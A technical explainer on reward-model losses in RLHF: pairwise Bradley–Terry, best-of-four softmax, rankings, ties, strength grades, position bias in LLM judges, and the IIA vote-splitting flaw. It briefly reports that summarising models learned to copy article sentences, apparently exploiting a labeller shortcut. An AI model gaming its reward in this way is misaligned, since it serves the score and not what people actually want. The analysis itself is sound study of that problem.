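# Reward-model losses beyond the single pair: best-of-four choices, rankings split into batched pairs, and margins

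## How a reward model learns from a comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits qualities that people can judge by comparing two replies but can't write down as a rule, such as whether a summary is useful or a reply is tactful. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons. It takes a prompt and a *completion*, meaning one answer generated for that prompt, and returns a single score. Later training adjusts the language model so that its completions score higher.

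Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train the reward model on them. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates completions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to build InstructGPT. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels. Its labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

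In that last step the reward model stands in for the labeller, and it does so on far more text than any labeller read. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained reward models on between 5,000 and 60,000 human choices and then used them to score two million completions. Any quirk in the scores gets amplified at that ratio. Their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. To limit the drift they subtracted a penalty from the score:

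$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the completion, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\rho$ the model it started from. The penalty grows as $\pi$ makes a completion more likely than $\rho$ did, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps $\pi$ producing text close to the kind on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

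RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, where they may not need a reward model. For other tasks, the method has changed little. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with the same pairwise loss derived in this section.

### From text to a score

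A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position its final layer produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, and an output layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers take off the output layer and put a *scalar head* in its place, usually a single linear function:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

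The vector $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the completion, $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $b$ is a learned constant. The last token is the natural place to read the score because the network processes tokens from left to right, so only the final hidden state depends on the whole prompt and completion. The head also produces outputs at earlier tokens, but the standard recipe discards them in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

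The head starts with random weights, while the network beneath it can already process language. Ouyang and colleagues began from their instruction-following model and kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even when the model it scored had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable. Training usually updates the whole network, but *OR Else* (2026) describes a set-up that saves compute by freezing a 1-billion-parameter network and training only a head of about a million parameters. The resulting model ordered only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The low accuracy may be due to freezing the network, or only to the network's small size.

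### From two scores to a loss

Nobody tells the reward model what score a completion deserves. The label records only that a labeller preferred one completion, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. So training needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice, and the usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that the chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

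$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times in four. Scores from a linear head can be negative, so we write each strength as $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_w}$ then leaves only the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

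The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a probability. The difference $d = r_w - r_l$, called here the *lead* of the preferred completion, is the log odds of the labeller's choice. A lead of 1 means odds of $e$ to 1 (about 2.72 to 1), or a probability of 0.731. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units, and a lead of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

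Training then follows maximum likelihood: find the weights that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm gives a quantity to minimise, the *pairwise loss*:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The other common way of writing it comes from substituting the definition of the sigmoid, since $-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \log(1+e^{-d})$:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_l - r_w}\right)$$

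This is the softplus form, named after the function $\log(1+e^z)$, and it appears in Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The two forms give the same value for every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accurately describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, since the input is the gap between two scores and the class is which completion won.

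For a lead of 1, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The table below covers other leads. All logarithms are natural. The last column, $1 - \sigma(d)$, is the probability the model gives to the option the labeller did not choose.

| Lead $d$ | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss | $1-\sigma(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
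| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The loss on a badly misordered pair grows roughly linearly with the gap between the two responses' scores. On a correctly ordered pair, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap widens but never reaches it.

That matters because labellers disagree. Suppose many people judged the same pair and 73.1% of them preferred $y_w$. The average loss over all their labels would be lowest at a lead of exactly 1, where it is 0.582. A lead of 3 would raise it to 0.856, because the minority's labels would add much more loss. With enough repeated labels, minimising the loss therefore produces a lead that matches how divided people are. Preference data rarely has many labels per pair, though. When a pair has one label, only the labels on similar pairs can limit its lead. A network that goes through the data repeatedly can memorise individual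 labels instead. Lambert says that a single pass is the most common practice for this reason, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that one pass worked better than the longer schedules it tested.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Their reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% accurate for held-out labellers.

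### What one comparison changes

The gradient of the loss shows what the optimiser does with a pair. Writing $\theta$ for all the weights of the reward model,

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta (r_w - r_l)$$

A gradient descent step pushes the preferred completion's score up and the other's down with equal force, proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the preferred completion's lead. This factor is 0.731 when $d = -1$, 0.269 when $d = 1$, and only 0.047 when $d = 3$, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

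This is only half of what determines the size of an update. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, look at the other factor, $\nabla_\theta(r_w - r_l)$. For the weights $w$ of the scalar head, the length of the gradient is exactly

$$\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr)\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states of the two completions. Two programs that differ by a single wrong line have nearly the same hidden state, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model has the order backwards. A polite refusal and a compliant reply to a dangerous request lie far apart and produce a strong one. Among pairs with nearly equal error, Xie and colleagues measured larger gradients where the hidden states lay further apart. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

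Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of a running average of the distance to that pair's own distance. They report gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category in experiments on base models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. It is an open question whether the gain holds for much larger reward models. The analysis is useful even without the remedy, because it gives a reason not to treat the loss on a pair as a measure of how much the model will learn from it.

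### Only differences matter

A score of 2 has no meaning by itself, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves that difference unchanged, so the probability, the loss and the gradient with respect to the scores also stay the same. The constant $b$ in the scalar head cancels for the same reason, so comparisons provide no information about its value.

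Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt also leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Both completions in a pair share the prompt, so $f(x)$ cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The data therefore cannot show whether a score of 2 on a cooking question is better than a score of 1 on a legal one. The paper also shows that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal language model under the penalised objective above, so in principle the ambiguity does no harm there.

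Developers set the zero point of the scores before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant so that their labellers' own demonstrations had an average score of 0. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Unlike shifting, scaling changes the probabilities the scores imply, though it keeps the completions in the same order. Doubling every score, for example, turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 2 and raises the implied probability from 0.731 to 0.881. It also makes the penalty for a given $\beta$ weaker relative to the reward.

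### More than one pair

Everything so far treats a label as one isolated pair, and labels often hold more. The Anthropic paper used the pairwise loss on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, by pairing each correct option with one randomly chosen wrong option. Its text remarks that training on all the options might do better, but the researchers did not try it. Others have departed from the single pair in these ways:

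- **A choice among four.** Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for the best of four completions and trained on all four scores at once.
- **A ranking split into pairs that are trained together.** Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine completions, then put every pair from one prompt into the same training batch.
- **A graded pair with a margin.** For Llama 2, Meta's researchers recorded how much better the preferred completion was and, as Lambert describes, subtracted a matching amount from the lead inside the loss.

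Lambert's judgement in late 2026 is that no modification of the pairwise loss has become the single best practice.

One small example is enough to compare them. A prompt has four completions, A, B, C and D. The labeller ranks them in that order, from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them like this:

| Completion | Labeller's place | Model's score | Model's place |
|---|---|---|---|
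| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 4 |

Four completions make six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly but scores B above A. If the labeller had compared only A and C, A would lead by 1 and the loss would be 0.313. When the labeller compares A and B, A is the preferred completion but trails by 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.269 and the loss is 1.313.

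If the scores were independent parameters, one gradient step of size 1 on that pair would raise A's score by 0.731 to 1.731 and lower B's by the same amount to 1.269, putting A above B. A real reward model computes all the scores from shared weights, so the same step also changes the scores of C and D, by amounts that depend on how similar their hidden states are to those of A and B.

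## Deciding what to ask the labeller

The developer has to choose the form of the label before choosing the loss, because a loss can only use what the labeller recorded. If the labeller ranks the four completions A, B, C, D, the developer can later extract the best-of-four choice, all six pairs, or any single pair. If the labeller only picks A as the best of four, the developer gets three pairs, A over each of the others, and no loss can recover whether C beat D. Even a full ranking doesn't record by how much A beat B.

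### Three protocols and their reasons

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four completions, so that the effort of reading the prompt was spread over more completions. This suited their summarising task well, because articles were up to 500 tokens long and summaries only up to 75. At full length, a labeller reads 650 tokens to compare two summaries and 800 to compare four, which is 23% more reading for twice as many summaries.

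Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine completions in order to collect comparisons faster. Half of their reward model's training prompts had 64 tokens or fewer, so reading those prompts only once can't have saved much time. More of the saving probably came from sorting. An efficient method can put nine completions in order with at most 19 comparisons, and at least 17 of the 36 pairs then follow by transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). The labellers also knew the completions well by the time they ranked them, because they first had to rate each one from 1 to 7 and answer a list of yes-or-no questions about it.

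For Llama 2, Meta's researchers went back to collecting one pair at a time, mainly because they wanted as many different prompts as possible. Labellers wrote a prompt, compared replies from two variants of the model, and graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. This produced about 1.4 million comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts could have produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many completions each ranking had. The two datasets may therefore have similar numbers of pairs, although Meta's covers up to forty times as many prompts.

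### How much a label can hold

The most information a label can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answers the labeller could have given.

| Label | Possible answers | Most information (bits) | Pairs it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One pair with four grades of strength | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 6 |
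| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 | 36 |

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but it carries only about half the 36 bits that independent pairs could carry, because transitivity fixes many of the pairs once the labeller has decided the others. A graded pair can carry three bits, but only one concerns which response is better, and the other two concern the strength of the preference.

These are ceilings, and noise lowers them a lot. Suppose one completion in every pair really is better, and each labeller independently picks it with the same probability $p$. Two labellers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labellers gives $p = 0.836$, and the information in one label falls from 1 bit to

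$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) = 0.36$$

The model is crude, since some pairs have no better answer, but it suggests that clearer instructions could help as much as a richer format.

### What a label costs

The time per label depends heavily on the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), judging chat replies took just under a minute on average. Comparisons in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) took about 10 minutes each because labellers checked the claims in long answers against the references.

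Similar completions take longer to compare. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers comparing answers in pairs. A pair took 7.3 minutes when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one capable model. Reward-model data often resembles the second case, so a pilot that uses models of mixed ability will tend to underestimate the cost of labelling.

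Once a labeller has read two long answers closely, answering further questions about them takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. This is a reason to ask for a ranking or a grade while the labeller has the text in mind, though the extra answers may not be useful. Nakano and colleagues also had labellers rate coherence and factual support, but training the reward model to predict some of this extra information did not significantly improve its accuracy.

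None of these figures compares the time to rank a set of responses with the time to judge the same pairs separately, so how much time ranking saved InstructGPT's labellers is unknown.

### How far labellers agree

In Ziegler and colleagues' study, two authors who labelled the same sets of four completions chose the same best one 62% of the time on a sentiment task and 61% on summaries of Reddit posts. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. Agreement involving hired labellers was much lower, at 38% to 46%. The main text gives 38% and 46% for authors against hired labellers, but the appendix gives those figures for pairs of hired labellers, and 44% and 38% for authors against hired labellers. If wrong picks fall evenly on the other three completions, agreement of 38% to 46% between labellers means that each choice carries 0.3 to 0.5 bits, out of a maximum of 2.

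InstructGPT's 72.6% looks far better than any of these, but it appears to be a rate per pair, where random choices would agree half the time. One rough correction is to divide the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. This gives $(0.61-0.25)/0.75 = 0.48$ for the authors on Reddit summaries and $(0.726-0.5)/0.5 = 0.45$ for the InstructGPT labellers, so the apparent advantage disappears.

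Even the corrected numbers measure different things. Suppose one labeller ranks the completions A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, but a best-of-four protocol would record only that they disagree. The tasks, the labellers and the similarity of the completions also differed. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's training labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, but a second group hired without that screening agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. An agreement rate is most useful for comparing two versions of the same task, such as before and after a change to the instructions.

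A ranking also assumes that a labeller's preferences fit into one order. Feng and colleagues tested something close to this assumption. For each question, people judged all 15 pairs among six answers twice, with the answers in opposite orders and a different person each time. The two judgements conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from varied models and on 33.2% when they came from one model. Getting a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, would require changing at least 2.2 of the 30 judgements per question on average with varied models, and at least 6.5 with one model.

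Most of those changes come from conflicting pairs, not circular preferences. Each conflicting pair needs at least one change by itself, which accounts for 2.2 of the first figure and 5.0 of the second. So a single order fits people's judgements well when the answers clearly differ in quality, and less well when they are close. A ranking interface hides this because it can't record a circle. The labeller has to break the circle somewhere, and the resulting pairs look consistent.

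### Ties

The three OpenAI and Meta projects that offered some way to express indifference each handled it differently. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to tie completions of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training. Meta's labellers had to choose, with "negligibly better/unsure" as the weakest grade. Nakano and colleagues kept ties as soft 50% labels, meaning that each completion counts as half a winner:

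$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss for a tied pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the two scores are equal. If one completion leads by 1, the loss rises to 0.813, and a gradient of magnitude 0.231 on each score moves them back together. Dropping the pair removes this gradient, so the label no longer discourages the model from giving two equally good completions very different scores.

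If an indifferent labeller picks at random, forcing a choice adds noise but leaves the average loss over many such pairs the same as with the 50% label. Labellers who can't decide may instead fall back on a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, which the reward model then learns.

Annotators may use a tie button inconsistently. On an image-judging task, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and that those who used ties more agreed less with the consensus. Some of them probably called ties where others could see a difference. Collecting ties still seems better, because a developer can drop them later but can't reconstruct them if they were never recorded. Rankings can include ties too. Annotators for *EditScore* (2025), a reward model for image editing, could group outputs of similar quality into tiers. Five outputs sorted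 into tiers of one, two and two give eight pairs with a winner and two ties.

### Scores and strength ratings

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for a score from 1 to 10 and derived everything else from it, but they gave this up. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, with one person's scores a stretched or squeezed version of the other's. When scores clustered on 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, as labellers adjusted to what the changing model produced.

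Comparisons avoid the problem of labellers using a rating scale differently. If one labeller scores two completions 7 and 8 and another scores them 3 and 9, both have put them in the same order. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. In the same study, annotators agreed more closely when they compared images in pairs.

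Pairwise comparison also did better when experts were the labellers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores from a detailed marking scheme, and took a median of 1.92 minutes rather than 4.73. But the better documents were usually longer. After follow-up comparisons that reversed which document was longer, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length. Some of the speed of pairwise judgement may therefore come from using length as a shortcut. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study with eight participants, found no significant difference in time between comparing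 and rating, so the time saving is not universal.

Asking labellers to rate the strength of a preference brings back part of the scale problem. Labellers can use the scale differently and still agree on which completion is better, but if the loss treats the rating as a quantity, "significantly better" has to mean the same thing from every labeller. Otherwise, someone who uses the top grade for every clear win would pull the scores on their prompts further apart than a more reserved colleague would, for reasons unrelated to the completions. Nakano and colleagues collected "better" and "much better" separately and merged them for training.

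The strength of a preference may still indicate how far to trust the label. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better (73.9%), and in 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The gap is 15 points with a standard error of about 11, so chance could explain it, though Meta's researchers also reported higher agreement on more distinct pairs. After this result, the memory study kept only the "much better" judgements, 291 of 673 strict preferences, but 75 repeated judgements are weak evidence for discarding more than half of those preferences.

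Strength ratings can still be useful. A developer who collects them should have all labellers grade a shared set of pairs, to check how differently they use the scale before training begins.

### When the labeller is a language model

Many developers now get some or all of their preference labels from language models. Feng and colleagues put the cost of 19,500 pairwise judgements by an inexpensive model at less than $7, and estimated that the same work would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days if people did it. The main reason to ask a labeller to compare more than two responses at once was to save reading time, and that saving hardly matters at these prices.

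The bigger problem is that the order of the answers can change the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models could not call a tie, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the set-up. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict in 50% of pairs. The two models at the ends of that range, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

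Ranking a whole list at once doesn't avoid this. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had language models rank candidates for a recommender system and found that shuffling the input could change which of two candidates the model preferred. Averaging the rankings from several shuffles helps, but it adds a lot of computation (*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, 2026). When models score each answer separately, they often give similar responses identical scores, which is why *TaP* (2025) uses pairwise comparison instead. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, also found that models favour a score partly because of its position in the list of options.

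A developer can show an AI labeller both orders of a pair, but a list of nine completions has 362,880 possible orders. Separate pairs judged in both orders are therefore a better default than one long ranking, even though judging all the pairs among the nine takes 72 calls. If the two verdicts on a pair conflict, the developer can record a tie and train on it with the 50% label. Feng and colleagues had the model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16.1%.

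## Training on a choice of the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models on best-of-four choices with one loss over all four scores. If the labeller picks completion $y_b$ out of $y_0$ to $y_3$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

The fraction is a *softmax*, which turns the four scores into four probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the labeller's choice. With two completions, this loss reduces to the pairwise loss.

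The equation in the 2019 paper lacks the minus sign. Minimising the expression as printed would push the probability of the labeller's choice towards zero, so anyone implementing the loss has to add the sign.

### One choice, step by step

In the running example, the reward model scores A, B, C and D at 1, 2, 0 and −1, and the labeller picks A. The exponentials of the scores are 2.718, 7.389, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. A's probability is therefore 2.718/11.475 = 0.237, and the loss is 1.440. A model that scored all four completions equally would have a loss of $\log 4 = 1.386$, so the current model does slightly worse than uniform guessing on this label.

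The gradient on each score is the completion's probability, minus 1 for the winner:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = b]$$

| Completion | Score | Probability | Gradient | Score after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 1 | 0.237 | −0.763 | 1.763 |
| B | 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 1.356 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 | −0.087 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | −1.032 |

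If the scores were independent parameters, this one step would put A above B and cut the loss to 0.633. The four gradients add up to zero, so a best-of-four choice, like a pair, gives no information about the overall level of the scores.

This calculation doesn't use the order of the losers. A labeller who ranks the completions A, B, C, D and one who ranks them A, D, C, B both pick A, so both produce the gradients in the table. B falls furthest because the model scores it highest, even though the labeller in the example ranks it second. The reward model can learn that B is better than D only from other choices, in which completions like B win.

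Another way to write the loss makes it easier to compare with the pairwise one:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Bigl(r_A - \log\sum_{j\neq A} e^{r_j}\Bigr)$$

This is the pairwise loss against a single composite rival, whose score is a soft maximum of the losers' scores, here 2.170, slightly above B's 2. A trails it by 1.170, which gives the same loss of 1.440. Adding a second copy of B to the set would raise the rival's score to 2.782, although the labeller would have nothing new to consider. The main objection to the loss is based on cases like this.

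### Where the softmax comes from

Ziegler and colleagues used the softmax without deriving it from a model of the labeller, although economists have had a suitable model since the 1970s. Applied to labelling, it assumes that the value a labeller sees in completion $i$ is the completion's score plus a random term, $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, and that the labeller picks the completion with the highest value. The random terms are independent draws from a standard *Gumbel distribution*, whose density has a single peak and a longer tail on the high side. The chance of a draw below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

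For A to win with value $u$, A's own value must be $u$ and every rival's value must be lower. Adding up over all possible $u$ gives

$$P(A) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_A)}\,e^{-e^{-(u-r_A)}} \prod_{j\neq A} e^{-e^{-(u-r_j)}}\,du$$

The first two factors are the Gumbel density for A, and the product is the chance that all the rivals fall short. All the double exponentials combine into one, $\exp(-e^{-u}S)$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{r_j}$ over all four completions. Substituting $s = e^{-u}$ then leaves an integral that is easy to solve:

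$$P(A) = e^{r_A}\int_0^\infty e^{-sS}\,ds = \frac{e^{r_A}}{S}$$

This is the softmax. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the same argument gives the Bradley–Terry model when there are two completions. The pairwise and best-of-four losses can therefore assume the same model of the labeller, and a developer could train on a mixture of pairs and fours without changing what the scores mean.

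The derivation relies mainly on the assumption of independence, which means that once we know the scores, a labeller's special liking for one completion doesn't help us predict how much they like another. This is plausible for four unrelated poems, but not for two summaries that differ by one adjective, because someone who likes one will nearly always like the other.

### What the loss has achieved

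Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 reward models started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the labels), in batches of 8 for the style tasks and 32 for summaries.

In the style tasks, models continued a passage of fiction in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and 5,000 labels were enough. Labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 labels did about equally well. For summaries, a model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained on human-written summaries in 97% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 80% on news articles, but it lost more often than not to a program that copied the first three sentences. The model also copied whole sentences, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news.

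These experiments have more historical interest than practical use in choosing between losses, because the team reported no pairwise model trained on the same labels. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, came closer to a direct comparison. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model directly, as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does, without training a separate reward model. A completion's score was how much more likely the model had become to produce it since training began. An existing reward model supplied the labels. One version of the language model learned from pairs and another from the best of five completions, through the same softmax.

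On the AlpacaEval 2 test set, the best-of-five version won 48.1% of comparisons against a reference model, and the pairwise version won 40.2%. Corrected for answer length, the figures were 41.3% and 41.2%, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical prompts, the best-of-five version led 35.6% to 32.6%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Comparisons like these can't reveal the weakness discussed in the rest of this section, because all the labels came from one reward model and are therefore consistent with each other.

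### When similar completions split the vote

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that the softmax loss can train a reward model to give higher scores to completions that most people dislike. They criticize the assumption of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which holds that the odds between two completions stay the same when others are added to the set. The softmax satisfies IIA because the odds between A and B are $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, which depends only on their own scores.

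Their first example has three messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people like dogs and half like cats, so they split evenly between "dog" and "cat", and the two messages should get equal scores. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it should get that score too. The softmax then gives each message a one-third chance of winning. But dog lovers have no reason to switch to a synonym for "cat", so half the people would still pick "dog", and the cat lovers would split between the other two, a quarter each. Adding "feline" therefore changes the odds of "dog" against "cat" from even to 2 to 1, which the softmax can't represent with fixed scores. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

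The damage is clearer when one side has a majority. Suppose 60% of people like completions $y_1$ and $y_2$, which are nearly identical, and 40% like $y_3$. People who like the first two pick between them at random. The recorded choices are then as follows:

| Completion | Share of people who like it | Share of best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 60% | 0.3 |
| $y_2$ | 60% | 0.3 |
| $y_3$ | 40% | 0.4 |

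The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities match the shares in the last column, so $y_3$ gets the highest score, ahead of each of the others by $\log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$. If the labellers had compared only $y_2$ and $y_3$, $y_2$ would have been ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Full rankings of the three would also have recorded that 60% of people put $y_3$ last.

A developer wouldn't notice this error by testing the reward model on more choices of the same kind, because the model predicts the shares perfectly and gives its top score to the completion that people pick most often from the three. The error does harm when reinforcement learning uses the score as a measure of how much people like a completion, which steers the language model towards $y_3$. Elections in which each voter names one candidate have the same flaw, since two similar candidates can split a majority and let a third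 win.

This happens only when the set contains several completions of the same kind and labellers disagree about which kind is better. If everyone preferred the first kind, the shares would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and $y_3$ would get the lowest score. Disagreement about individual completions rather than kinds also does no harm, because the independent Gumbel terms describe it.

The pairwise loss uses the same formula but avoids this problem when the labellers actually saw pairs. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, a general study of softmax choice, Pitis (2026) explains that IIA holds trivially with two options because there is no third option whose presence could change the odds. Pitis finds the assumption compelling when the options are independent and unsuitable when they are similar.

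### How lopsided the samples must be

In practice a language model generates the completions, so nobody fixes how many of each kind a labeller sees. Xu and colleagues worked out when random sampling leads to the wrong result. They assume two kinds of completion and two types of people. Each person likes one kind and is indifferent among completions of that kind. Write $\zeta$ for the share of the language model's samples that are of the majority's kind, and $K$ for the number of completions in each set. The reward model prefers the wrong kind if the majority's share of the people is below

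$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{K}}{1 - \zeta^{K} - (1-\zeta)^{K}}$$

A set that contains only one kind of completion gives no information about which kind is better, so only mixed sets count. $F$ is the average share of the majority's preferred kind within the mixed sets. That kind gets the higher score only if the share of people who prefer it exceeds $F$.

With $\zeta = 0.8$ and four completions, the numerator is $0.8 - 0.4096 = 0.3904$ and the denominator is $1 - 0.4096 - 0.0016 = 0.5888$, so $F = 0.663$. A 60% majority is below this threshold, so it loses. The table gives the majority needed in some other cases.

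| Completions per set | $\zeta = 0.5$ | $\zeta = 0.6$ | $\zeta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.557 | 0.663 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.769 |

With pairs, any majority wins, however lopsided the samples are. With larger sets, $F$ rises towards $\zeta$ but never exceeds it when $\zeta$ is above one half, so the reversal happens only if the language model produces the popular kind more often than the population favours it. For example, if 60% of the population favours one kind and the model produces that kind 60% of the time, the reversal doesn't happen at any set size.

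Reinforcement learning can remove that safety, because it is meant to make popular completions more common. For a 60% majority and sets of four, the reversal begins once about 68% of the samples are popular ones. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting summary labels on fresh samples while the language model trained, and retrained the reward model 19 times. In principle, a loop like that could improve the language model until its samples cross the threshold, and then the next reward model would push it back. Nobody has shown that this happened in their experiments.

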